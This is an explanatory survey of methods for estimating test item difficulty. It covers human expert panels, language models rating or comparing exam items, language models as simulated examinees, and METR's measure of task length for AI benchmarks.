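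The typical error is also an incomplete measure. On the road haulage exam, someone who knew nothing about the items could have achieved the same error by guessing the average pass rate every time. The SAT judges had clearly learned something from reading their items. On the GCSE papers, the judgements lowered the typical error only from about 22 points to about 20. Some judges do better on both measures. When four judges ranked 86 arithmetic items from high school admissions tests, their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the real pass rates and a typical error of about 14 points. Bejar suggests that mathematics might be easier to judge than writing because the operation needed to solve a problem largely determines how hard it is.

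A correlation found in one study may therefore not hold for another set of drafts. Experts who rank a varied set quite well will probably do worse at ranking the rest once the designer has removed the obviously easy and obviously hard ones.

### Why judges are better at order than at levels

Suppose four items have true pass rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and a judge estimates 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. The judge ranks the items correctly and the correlation is 1, but the estimate for the hardest item is 20 points too high.

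Judges often rate hard items as easier than they are and easy items as harder. In 1947, Tinkelman asked 30 professional examiners to estimate the pass rates of 100 items in a police recruitment test. Quek reports that a typical examiner's estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with the real pass rates, but the examiners also made this mistake. Bramley cites both old and recent evidence of the same tendency. Judges who are unsure about an item have good reason to stay near the average, since an extreme estimate risks a bigger error.

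A panel can also be too optimistic or too pessimistic about all the items at once. Judges estimating a pass rate need to know how able the candidates are, how well they have prepared and what their teachers have covered. They can ignore much of this when judging which of two items is harder, because stronger candidates tend to do better on both. Researchers can correct estimates that are generally too high, too low or too close together by fitting a straight line to items with known pass rates from the same kind of test, but this does not correct a wrong order.

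### Agreement is not accuracy

Judges may agree because they are right or because they all make the same mistake. A study of Swedish licensing exams distinguishes these two explanations unusually well. Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency between inter-institutional panels*, had two panels of dental teachers at different universities rate the same 267 items. Each judge answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether a barely competent dentist would get the item right. The judges did not meet, and the second panel did not see the first panel's ratings.

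The two panels' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with each other, but only 0.49 and 0.45 with the results of the candidates, who were dentists trained outside the EU. Both panels also set expectations about 11 or 12 points above what the candidates achieved. Some of the mismatch may arise because the teachers were asked about a barely competent dentist by Swedish standards, and the candidates had trained elsewhere. But the teachers shared a view of what makes a dental question hard, and it only partly matched what the candidates found hard. On prosthodontics (crowns and dentures), the panels' ratings had almost no relation to the results.

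Shared errors also limit what a designer can gain by adding judges. Let v be the correlation between one judge's ratings and the real difficulties, and let w be the correlation between two judges' ratings. Put every judge's ratings on a scale with a variance of 1, and assume that the judges are interchangeable. The average of k judges then has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)w)/k, and its correlation with the real difficulties is:

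r = v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)w)

As k grows, mistakes peculiar to one judge average out, but mistakes that all the judges make remain, so the correlation approaches a ceiling of v/√w. Researchers call v the validity of a judge's ratings and w their reliability. The same formula works for a whole panel, using the validity and reliability of its average rating.

For the ten medical lecturers, Kassab and colleagues, who also tested a panel of language models, report a validity of 0.437 and a reliability of 0.738. The ceiling is 0.437/√0.738, or 0.51. The formula gives these correlations for panels of other sizes:

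| Judges of the same kind | Correlation with real pass rates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.51 |

Going from one judge to ten is well worth the effort, but the next ten add only 0.03. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because the pass rates came from just 73 students and so contain some sampling error. Giving judges better information raised the ceiling itself, which adding more judges could not do. For Hoffman and colleagues' judges, who had anchor items and a reliability of 0.73, the same calculation gives a ceiling between 0.76 and 0.85.

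The formula is harder to apply to Bejar's four test developers, because they discussed every item before rating it and all used the same table of averages. Their ratings in the final session had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.95, which overstates how similar their independent judgements would have been. With reliability that high, the formula gives an improvement in the correlation of no more than about 5%, however many similar raters are added. New raters who worked alone might have improved it more.

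Bejar considered using more raters. Each cost about $2 per item, so 20 raters would have cost $2,000 for a set of 50 items, half the price of a pretest in 1981. Rating is also quick. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025), three professors took an average of two and a quarter hours to estimate pass rates for 112 true/false questions on machine learning, though one declined to rate 22 questions for lack of specific knowledge. But adding raters doesn't improve the estimates much if they all tend to make the same errors.

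Choosing the right judges may matter more than their number. Averaging the estimates of all 30 police examiners in Tinkelman's study raised the correlation from 0.53 for a typical examiner to 0.76. By the formula, averaging more such examiners could raise it only to about 0.77. Tinkelman then used half of the items to find the three best examiners, and their combined estimates for the other half were as accurate as those of the whole group. However, he needed the real pass rates of 50 items to find those three.

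## Language models as judges of difficulty on human exams

Human exams are the best test of whether LLM raters can do the job of an Angoff panel, because exam boards already know the real pass rates. In studies from 2025 and 2026, capable models' ratings mostly correlated with the real difficulties at 0.3 to 0.6, about as well as human experts' ratings do. A few correlations were much higher, up to 0.87, but only on sets of items that were unusually easy to rank by difficulty.

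### What researchers ask the model to do

In the simplest format, the model rates one item at a time. Xiong and colleagues tested this on two US licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. They told each model that it was an experienced item writer and psychometrician, and gave it the question, the options and the correct answer. The model reasoned in writing, then gave a percentile from 0 (the item that most candidates get right) to 100 (the item that fewest get right). Because the model received only text, they also told it that candidates could see any missing figures, so a missing figure did not make an item harder.

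For pairwise judgement, the researchers told the model that it was a candidate taking the exam. They showed it two items with their answers and asked which one fewer candidates would get right, and where candidates were most likely to go wrong. Models sometimes favour an item because of its position, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. If the model changed its answer, each item got half a win. They compared each item with at least 40 others and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a difficulty scale.

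Researchers can also give the model a rubric that describes easy and hard items. In a second study, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write the rubrics. It received 466 USMLE items and 370 PANCE items with their real difficulties, sorted into five bands, and described what the items in each band had in common. Twelve models then rated new items with and without the rubric.

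In the last format, the language model describes items and a statistical model predicts their difficulty. Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, worked with 5,170 maths and reading items for US children from kindergarten to fifth grade. They had GPT-4o answer 20 questions about each maths item and 13 about each reading item, such as how plausible the wrong options were and whether the item needed several steps of reasoning. They then trained ensembles of decision trees on about 2,000 items per subject to predict difficulty from these answers, the grade and the word count. Unlike asking a model to rate or compare items, this format requires many items with known difficulties.

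### Ratings and comparisons on medical exams

Xiong and colleagues had six open-weight models rate the difficulty of exam items and also compare the same items in pairs. The comparisons correlated better with real difficulty than the ratings did in 11 of 12 cases. The best judge was Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model from Google. Its comparisons had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.42 on the USMLE and 0.44 on the PANCE, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for its ratings. It picked the harder item of a pair about 64% of the time, and more than 80% when the two items were furthest apart in difficulty.

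The pairwise format may not explain all of the improvement over ratings, because it used about 40 model calls per item instead of one, and the two prompts gave the model different roles. With five comparisons per item, Gemma 4's correlations were 0.38 and 0.40, better than a single rating on the USMLE and slightly worse on the PANCE. The study did not test averaging many ratings, which might have closed some of the gap. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, which tested 21 models on four exams, found that averaging four ratings, each from a slightly different prompt, raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35.

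With pairwise judgement, 10 to 15 comparisons per item gave most of the models about 95% of the correlation they reached with 40. For 200 draft items, ten comparisons each would mean 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. But more comparisons don't make a poor judge better. The older Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of about 0.06 on the PANCE with either 5 or 40 comparisons per item. Consistent answers don't show that a model judges difficulty well either, since Gemma gave the same answer in both orders for 82% of pairs.

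Xiong and colleagues then fitted regression models to items with known difficulties, using the comparisons, the ratings, simple features such as question length, and signals from language models that had answered the items as simulated examinees. On held-out items, predictions from the best combinations of these predictors correlated with actual difficulty at 0.447 on the USMLE and 0.494 on the PANCE. Using only the pairwise comparisons and simple features together gave 0.425 and 0.450, and the gains from adding the other predictors were small enough to be due to chance. The PANCE test set had only 158 items, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.494 runs from 0.37 to 0.61.

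A single rating from Claude Opus 5 did equally well on the same items, at 0.443 and 0.488. Exam boards that must keep their items secret would therefore lose little by using open-weight models. But unlike Opus 5, the combinations had learned from hundreds of items with known difficulties. A designer without such items would have to rely on an open model's comparisons alone. Gemma 4's comparisons did nearly as well, but the designer would have to choose a model without known difficulties to test it on, and the worst of the six was close to useless.

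### What a rubric adds

According to Opus 5's rubrics, question length, the number of options and the presence of images have little to do with difficulty. All the clues in an easy item lead to the same answer, while a hard item may have a prominent clue that supports a wrong answer, or several defensible options. Items can also be hard because they depend on a fact that candidates cannot work out. One PANCE item describes a woman who wants a copper contraceptive coil and asks which condition in her history rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, because of a rarely taught connection with copper, but her history also includes a blood clot and an ectopic pregnancy, which are more familiar warning signs.

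The rubrics improved the level of the ratings more than their order. Without a rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol gave PANCE items an average percentile of 12 and never went above 58, though the real percentiles average about 50. With one, its average rose to 20 and its highest rating to 92. Xiong and colleagues also measured how well the ratings matched the five difficulty bands, using quadratic weighted kappa:

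κ = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

Here O is the number of items with each combination of real and predicted band, E is the number expected by chance, and w is the squared distance between the two bands, so a miss by two bands counts four times as much as a miss by one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With the rubric, Opus 5's kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.33 on the USMLE and from 0.16 to 0.25 on the PANCE. But the rank correlations of all five commercial models fell on both exams, by only about 0.01 for Opus 5. The researchers suggest that the models may already have been using much of what the rubrics stated.

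Showing models example items of known difficulty hasn't reliably improved their judgments, although such anchor items do seem to help human judges who know the candidates. Razavi and Powers found no improvement when they gave GPT-4o examples of easy and hard items. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models label items from a college admission test of reading and writing as easy, medium or hard. Three labelled examples raised GPT-5's kappa from 0.20 to between 0.22 and 0.25, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 0.58 to around 0.5.

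### Why the results range so widely

The lowest correlations for capable models come from a study of the ENEM, Brazil's national exam for students finishing high school. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM items. They tried up to eight prompts per model, and even the best combination of model and prompt had a correlation of only 0.37 with actual difficulty. The table compares this with results from other studies.

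| Study | Exam | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razavi and Powers | School maths and reading, six grades | Features and fitted trees | 0.87 in both subjects |
| Razavi and Powers | Same items | GPT-4o ratings, adjusted by grade | 0.83 and 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | Reading and writing | GPT-4.1 labels, best setting | 0.60 |
| Kassab and colleagues | Medical school exam | Average of five models | 0.55 |
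| Xiong and colleagues | PANCE | Claude Opus 5 rating | 0.49 |
| Xiong and colleagues | USMLE | Claude Opus 5 rating | 0.44 |
| *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* | Average of four exams | GPT-4.1 rating | 0.44 |
| Brant and colleagues | ENEM | Best model and prompt | 0.37 |

The school results are so high largely because they mix items from six grades. In maths, the average difficulty rises from −3.5 logits in kindergarten to 0.15 in fifth grade. Guessing the average difficulty of an item's grade would give a correlation of about 0.79 in maths and 0.70 in reading, calculated from the study's averages and errors. The figures for GPT-4o's ratings also benefit from these grade differences, because Razavi and Powers converted the ratings into difficulties with a separate equation for each grade, fitted to real results.

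Within a single grade, the ratings were much less informative. They explained at most 23% of the variation in difficulty in any maths grade, and essentially none in first grade. The fitted features did better, with random forests giving correlations of 0.37 to 0.70 within maths grades and 0.62 to 0.82 within reading grades. Pooling the grades made the ratings look better, and a benchmark that mixed one-line bug fixes with week-long projects would do the same for a rater.

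Difficulty is especially hard to predict on medical licensing exams. Their item writers follow rules against padding, needlessly complex wording and options that give away the answer, which removes many of the clues a rater could use. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained a model on text features from 12,038 USMLE items, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with actual difficulty. No single feature had a correlation above about 0.11.

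Training on known difficulties can still help when an item's text contains more clues to its difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a small language model from 2020, on about 1,000 of their reading and writing items. It reached a kappa of 0.625 on 217 new items, compared with 0.578 for GPT-4.1 at its best setting. GPT-4.1's figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose that setting by comparing results on the same 217 items.

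Models might also do well because they have seen the items before, but nothing in these results suggests that memorised difficulties explain the higher correlations. The USMLE items have been public since 2024, while the real difficulties of the PANCE items were never public. Yet 11 of the 12 models in the rubric study ranked the PANCE items by difficulty more accurately than the USMLE items. Brant and colleagues found low correlations on the ENEM, even though Brazil has published both the items and their difficulties. Their study is not a clean test of exposure, however, because they used older models and translated the items into English, with text descriptions in place of images.

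### New versions can change the level of the ratings

When a company releases a new version of a model, its difficulty ratings can become much more lenient or severe. Wang and colleagues gave the same prompt to several generations of OpenAI models at their default settings:

| Model | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
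| GPT-5 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Kappa fell by more than half from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but the rank correlation barely changed. GPT-5 ranked the items about as well as GPT-4.1 did, but it labelled nearly all of them easy or medium. Of the 65 items that were hard for students, GPT-5 labelled none as hard and GPT-5.4 labelled three. A designer who kept only the drafts that a model labelled hard might get a reasonable selection from one model version and almost nothing from the next.

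A model's settings can matter as much as its version. GPT-5's kappa was 0.41 with minimal reasoning and 0.20 at its default reasoning level. GPT-4.1's kappa was 0.58 at temperature 0, the setting that makes output most predictable, and 0.45 at the default temperature of 1. In the ENEM study, GPT-4o's ratings of a typical item varied across the eight prompts with a standard deviation of 1.6 points on a ten-point scale.

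Repeated runs with the same prompt can also differ, though often by less. In *The “Easy Trap”*, La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues had four AI systems rate the difficulty of 32 arithmetic items five times each, on a scale from 1 to 100. Gemini's ratings of 10 of the 11 fraction items changed from run to run, but its ratings of the item that all the systems underestimated most ranged only from 10 to 15.

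These shifts make it important to record the exact model version and settings. Kassab and colleagues compared a panel of models with human judges, but their article identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.4 in one place and GPT-5.2 in others, so nobody could repeat that part of the study with confidence. Designers who use ratings over a long period could keep a fixed set of items with known difficulties and have each new model version rate them before trusting the level of its ratings.

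### Whether capable models can see what weak students find hard

A common explanation for these errors is the "curse of knowledge," in which a model that solves an item easily fails to predict that a weak student would struggle with it. There is good evidence that models underestimate difficulty. All ten models in the ENEM study rated the items too easy on average, and OpenAI's o3 was about three points too low on the ten-point scale. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the USMLE items in the hardest third for people. GPT-5 answered the most items correctly across the four exams, but its difficulty estimates had a lower average correlation with student difficulty (0.34) than GPT-4.1's (0.44).

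The strongest models are mostly among the best at ranking items by difficulty, whereas they should be the worst if knowledge also prevented models from doing this. Claude Opus 5 ranked items better than the other 11 models on both medical exams, while several of the small open-weight models had correlations below 0.2 on at least one of them. GPT-5's average correlation was low, but on the USMLE, where models found the items easiest, its correlation of 0.36 was the highest of all 21 models.

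Models' difficulty ratings also seem only weakly related to whether they answer the items correctly themselves. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* checked whether each model rated the items it got wrong as harder. The average AUC was 0.56, only slightly better than chance.

A different prompt can recover some of the missing information about students. On a larger set of 1,338 items, Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to judge difficulty as a weak student, which raised its kappa from 0.14 to 0.43 and its rank correlation from 0.38 to 0.50. The same instruction made GPT-4.1 label many more items as hard but slightly lowered its rank correlation, from 0.49 to 0.47. These results are not independent of those in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, which shares several authors and reports the same starting correlations for what appears to be the same set of items.

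Naming a particular group of students has had less effect. Brant and colleagues added phrases such as "students in Finland" to the prompt for four models, covering seven countries. The average ratings differed by only about 0.35 points between countries. Only one model's differences followed the countries' ranks in PISA, an international survey of students' skills.

On the ENEM, o3's difficulty ratings had a typical error of 3.5 points. Adding a fixed number of points, chosen from real results, to every rating cut that error to 1.8 points but left the order of the items unchanged. Giving every item the average difficulty would still have produced a smaller typical error, 1.2 points.

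The curse of knowledge is a more convincing explanation for particular mistakes. La Hadi and colleagues compared the four systems' difficulty ratings with the answers of 770 Indonesian undergraduates. The systems ranked the arithmetic items fairly well, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.70, but missed some widespread misconceptions. Only 34% of the students got 100 ÷ ½ right. A common wrong answer was 50, as if dividing always made a number smaller. The systems gave this item an average difficulty rating of 12 out of 100. Another item asked students to estimate 12/13 + 7/8, which is close to 2. Only 38% got it right, and common wrong answers were 19 and 21, the sums of the numerators and of the denominators. Its average rating was 13.

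La Hadi and colleagues argue that models judge an item by where its topic comes in the school curriculum, and fractions come early. The models' training data probably included descriptions of these misconceptions, since researchers have documented them widely, but the models didn't apply that knowledge when rating the items. These two examples are among the five worst misses on fraction items, so they show what kind of mistake to expect but not how often it happens. Human experts can also be too optimistic, as the Swedish dental teachers were.

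### A panel of models against a panel of lecturers

Kassab and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models and human judges. At the medical school where ten lecturers rated 120 exam questions, five models received the same training slides, past grades and correct answers, and gave their own Angoff estimates. The models' average estimates correlated at 0.55 with the students' pass rates, compared with 0.44 for the lecturers. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The two panels' pass marks were almost identical, at 68.9% and 69.1%, and each of the 73 students had the same result under either mark. Both panels had seen the same past grades, which makes this agreement weaker evidence that the models judge difficulty as the lecturers do.

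The formula for panels of judges separates the quality of the raters from their number. The five models' average had a reliability of 0.823, so adding more models of the same kind could raise the correlation to at most 0.552/√0.823, or 0.61. For lecturers, the limit was 0.51. The formula also gives a correlation of about 0.42 for a typical single model and 0.24 for a typical single lecturer. One model therefore judged difficulty on this exam nearly as well as the whole panel of ten lecturers, but the estimate is rough because it comes from one exam with 73 students.

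Larger panels of models have the same problem as larger panels of experts, because their members share mistakes. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* found that capable models agreed with one another more than with the real difficulties. The researchers averaged the models' ratings, adding one model at a time from best to worst. On SAT maths, the correlation rose from 0.56 for the best model to 0.66 for the best 14, then fell as they added weaker ones. On the USMLE, adding models to the best one made the ranking of questions worse from the start. The researchers needed the real difficulties to put the models in order, so a designer without them would have to guess which models to include.

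### How close this comes to replacing a pretest

Bejar's standard for replacing a pretest was a correlation of about 0.80. Only results from the school tests exceeded it, and in those studies the researchers had either mixed the grades or trained on about 2,000 items with known difficulties. On the medical licensing exams, even the best combinations fell far short. The lowest typical error on the USMLE was only 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average difficulty for every item.

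The small-sample formula for pretests can be used to compare a model's rating with the answers of a few candidates. The difficulties of the PANCE items have a standard deviation of about one logit, or roughly 0.2 in pass rates. If the average pass rate is 0.7, the answers of one randomly chosen candidate would correlate at about 0.44 with the true pass rates. The correlation would be 0.57 with two candidates and 0.81 with eight. By this estimate, Claude Opus 5's rating, with a correlation of 0.49, contains about as much information about the order of the items as the answers of one or two candidates.

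That is close to what Benton found for human experts on GCSE maths papers, and a model's rating is much quicker to obtain. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the correlations are too low for the ratings to replace pretests, but suggest using the ratings to flag items that look unusually easy or hard, so experts can review those items before any candidate sees them.

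## Language models as stand-in examinees

Language models can also serve as simulated examinees, answering the items as students would in a pretest rather than rating their difficulty. In the best large study, simulated pass rates correlated with real ones at about 0.8, well above the correlation for most ratings by models or experts. Many other attempts have done no better than ratings, and some have barely beaten guessing.

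### From simulated answers to difficulties

A simulated pretest needs examinees who differ in ability. If they all give the same answers, every pass rate is 0% or 100%, and two items that everyone fails look equally hard. Researchers have varied ability by telling one model to play students of different levels, by using many different models, and by training models to answer as people of a given ability would.

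*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used role-play to simulate school classes. The researchers took 631 multiple-choice maths items for 4th, 8th and 12th grade from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which publishes the share of US students who got each item right. For each item, they prompted a model 300 times, each time to answer as one student. The prompt gave the student's grade and described one of the assessment's four achievement levels. Each class had 75 students below the basic level, 105 at basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced.

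The researchers marked every answer right or wrong and compared the simulated pass rates with the real ones. They also fitted a Rasch model, with one ability for each achievement level, to estimate each item's difficulty. When every simulated student answers every item, Rasch difficulties and pass rates rank the items in the same order. The Rasch model matters more when different students answer different items, or when a test developer needs the difficulties on an existing scale.

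The researchers tried ten open-weight models. The table shows some of the correlations between simulated and real pass rates, and the share of items that each model solved when it wasn't playing a student.

| Simulated class | Items solved | 4th grade | 8th grade | 12th grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
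| Average of all ten models | – | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average of three Gemma models | – | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The correlations in the last row are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the three Gemma models for their good results. But averaging all ten models, which required no such choice, did nearly as well in two of the three grades. Smaller classes also did fairly well. With 50 students instead of 300, Gemma 2 9B's correlations were 0.62, 0.57 and 0.67. Giving those 50 students varied first names raised the correlations to 0.72, 0.66 and 0.74, though the reason is unknown.

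The same models were very poor at judging difficulty directly. When the researchers asked them what percentage of students would answer correctly, the correlations with the real figures ranged only from −0.14 to 0.14. GPT-4o did no better, at 0.01 to 0.15. The models are therefore unlikely to have simply memorised the published pass rates. But these results may exaggerate the advantage of simulation, since *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports a correlation of 0.55 between GPT-4o's ratings of SAT maths items and their real difficulty.

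The simulated students' wrong answers were much less realistic. Their most common wrong answer matched the real students' most common one on only 31% to 47% of items, depending on the model. On a four-option item, picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time.

Role-play can also produce a realistic average pass rate when the pass rates for individual items are far off. Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026), in *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, had GPT-4 fill in answer sheets for 671 imaginary candidates on a 30-item English reading test. They matched the candidates' levels to those of 671 real ones and gave the model a syllabus for each level. The average simulated pass rate was 55%, against a real one of 57%, but individual items were off by as much as 46 points. The simulated pass rates fell steadily from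 the start of the test to the end. They correlated at 0.45 with the real ones, calculated from the published figures, but a prediction that simply ranked each item as harder than the one before would correlate at 0.42.

### Training models to answer at a given ability

A model may need training before it can follow an instruction to answer like a student of a given ability. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used 49 reading questions for US 6th graders and 50 Java programming exercises from a college course, all of which need a written answer. They first trained a small Llama model to reproduce real students' answers, given the question and the student's ability. Then, using pairs of real answers to the same question, they trained it to prefer the one that a student of that ability was more likely to have written, according to an IRT model. To estimate the difficulty of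 new questions, they generated thousands of answers, scored them with a second trained model, and fitted an IRT model to the scores.

Before training, the stated ability had almost no relation to the marks. Afterwards, the two had a rank correlation of 0.77 for reading and 0.56 for Java. The estimated difficulties of new questions correlated with the real ones at 0.67 for reading and 0.39 for Java. For reading, the researchers got 0.60 without simulation by giving each new question the difficulty of the most similar old one. For Java, averaging the difficulties of the five most similar exercises gave only 0.19, so simulation helped more there.

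Maeda (2024), in *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, trained a separate model for each of 61 ability levels, from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1. He used 396 English grammar items that real students had already answered. For each item, he calculated how likely a student at each level was to choose each option, and trained the model for that level to give the same probabilities. He then had the models answer 70 new items, sampling the models in proportion to how common each ability level was among real students.

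The models' chances of answering the new items correctly correlated at 0.82 with those of real students at the same ability. That figure pools all ability levels, so it partly reflects that less able examinees get more items wrong. The correlation was 0.49 for the items' pass rates, which a designer needs to rank the items, and only 0.08 for the difficulty parameter b.

The result for b was so poor because of 11 items on which ability made almost no difference to the models' answers, or even a negative one. In the two-parameter model, a(θ − b) can also be written as aθ + d, where d = −ab. The difficulty is therefore:

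b = −d / a

When the discrimination a is close to zero, a small error in it changes b greatly. With d = −0.2, for example, b is 0.4 if a is 0.5, but 4 if a is 0.05. Without the 11 items, the correlation for b rose to 0.59. A test developer could find such items without human data, because their estimated discrimination is near zero or negative. But the developer would have no usable difficulty estimate for about one item in six.

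Both methods need plenty of answers from real students to similar items, which the designer of a new kind of test doesn't have.

### Why stronger models can be worse stand-ins

Buhl (2025), in *The answer may vary*, gave 60 anaesthesiology questions to clinical fellows (doctors in specialist training) and ran five language models on the same questions 100 times each. The fellows averaged 57%, and the models between 58% and 85%. Three models' per-question pass rates correlated weakly with the fellows' (0.28 to 0.29), while those of the two highest-scoring models did not correlate. With only 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.28 runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.50, so the difference between the models could be partly due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 also answered consistently from run to run, so 100 runs of either model were more like one examinee than 100 different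 ones.

One reason for such a pattern is that strong models make too few errors. Suppose a model attempts each item once and fails a share f of them. Its results sort the items into just two groups, failed and solved. The best case is that the failed items are exactly the ones people find hardest. In a long list of n items, the failed items' average rank is then n/2 above that of the solved ones, and the standard deviation of the ranks is n/√12. This gives the highest possible rank correlation with human difficulty:

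ρ(max) = √(3f(1 − f))

A model that fails half the items could reach 0.87, but one that fails 3% could reach only 0.30.

A strong model told to act like a weak student often still gets almost every question right. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six models reading questions that Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had answered. The pupils averaged 69%, while the models, playing a typical 5th grader who "may not always answer correctly", scored 96% to 99%. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) calls this competence leakage. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, telling models to answer as weak students typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers instead treated their 21 models as a class and fitted a Rasch model to the answers. The resulting difficulties had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.13 on the USMLE and 0.39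 on SAT maths, about the same as a typical model's difficulty ratings.

Models can also fail different items from the ones people fail. The top model in Buhl's study failed 15% of the questions. If those had been the questions the fellows found hardest, the correlation would have been about 0.6. Balog and Bakken changed a model's correct answers to wrong ones at random until its average score matched the pupils', but the correlation between its pass rates and theirs stayed near zero. Matching the number of errors people make is therefore not enough to predict which items they will find hard.

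They had more success limiting what the model could remember. The model had to pick out at most two facts relevant to the question, then answer from those facts without the text. For Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the correlation with the pupils' pass rates from 0.24 to 0.46. But random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because a guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right and very few of those that require ticking several boxes. The pass rates of two separate groups of real pupils had a correlation of 0.90.

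Weaker models are not always better stand-ins, however. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 27B solved about as many items as Llama 3 8B (83% and 81%), but its simulated classes had correlations above 0.70, compared with 0.44 or less for Llama's. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) found no clear effect of size among 18 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can vary between items even if the model gets them all right. Their correlations were mostly weak (the best set, on English reading items, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56), and they advise against using untrained models to pilot exams. Xiong and colleagues found these probabilities more informative than right-or-wrong marks on medical exams, where the best of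 13 models reached 0.33 and 0.39.

Strong models may do best when the prompt says exactly what a student doesn't know. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 15 items on subtracting fractions that 536 US middle-school students had taken. They listed five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which ones each simulated student had mastered. With randomly chosen combinations of skills, the rank correlation for Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning rose from 0.24 to 0.86. Without reasoning, the same model reached only 0.54. The test is very small and narrow, and researchers had identified the skills it requires long before. Few designers could write such a list for a varied set of new tasks.

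### A proxy for people, a pretest on models

In all these studies, the target population is people, so a model's answers are a proxy for human answers. They are useful only if models and people find the same items hard, and researchers need human results to check that. When the target population is models, the answers are a small pretest. If three out of five models solve a draft task, the designer has real results from members of the target population.

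The method was first used to estimate how hard items are for models. As Maeda recounts, Lalor and colleagues (2019) trained 1,000 models to recognise the sentiment of a text, such as whether a review is positive. They corrupted a different share of the training data each time so that the models would vary in accuracy, then used the models' answers to estimate how hard each item was. Maeda adapted the idea to exams for people.

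If most medical students fail a question that 20 out of 21 models solve, the models' results can mislead an exam board about how hard the question is for students, but they correctly show a benchmark designer that it is easy for models. The designer can therefore have models answer as accurately as possible, and has no reason to make them imitate students or withhold correct answers.

The only remaining proxy problem is then that the models in the trial may not resemble the models of interest, which may be larger, newer or not yet built. The usual limits of a small pretest also apply, including the limit on rank correlation, which is as low for a model that fails 97% of the items as for one that fails 3%.

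## Asking people and language models which tasks models will fail

Benchmark designers need to predict what AI models will get wrong, which is less familiar than the exam rater's job of predicting what people will get wrong. Ordering tasks by how long they take a skilled person roughly matches their difficulty for models when those times range from seconds to days, but it helps much less when the times are similar. Researchers have also had people and language models rate other features of tasks, with mixed results.

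### How long the task takes a person

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the software tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take people 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are machine learning research problems with eight hours allotted to each. METR's staff and outside professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, METR used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length, and for 21 tasks its researchers estimated the length.

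METR then ran each model about eight times on each task. Average success fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, so going from one minute to two lowered success about as much as going from one hour to two. Human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success (R² = 0.8). That is a correlation of about 0.9, higher than the 0.80 Bejar set as the standard for replacing a pretest.

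METR describes each model with this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the form of an IRT model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR bases the difficulty on how long people take, so it is available before any model has run.

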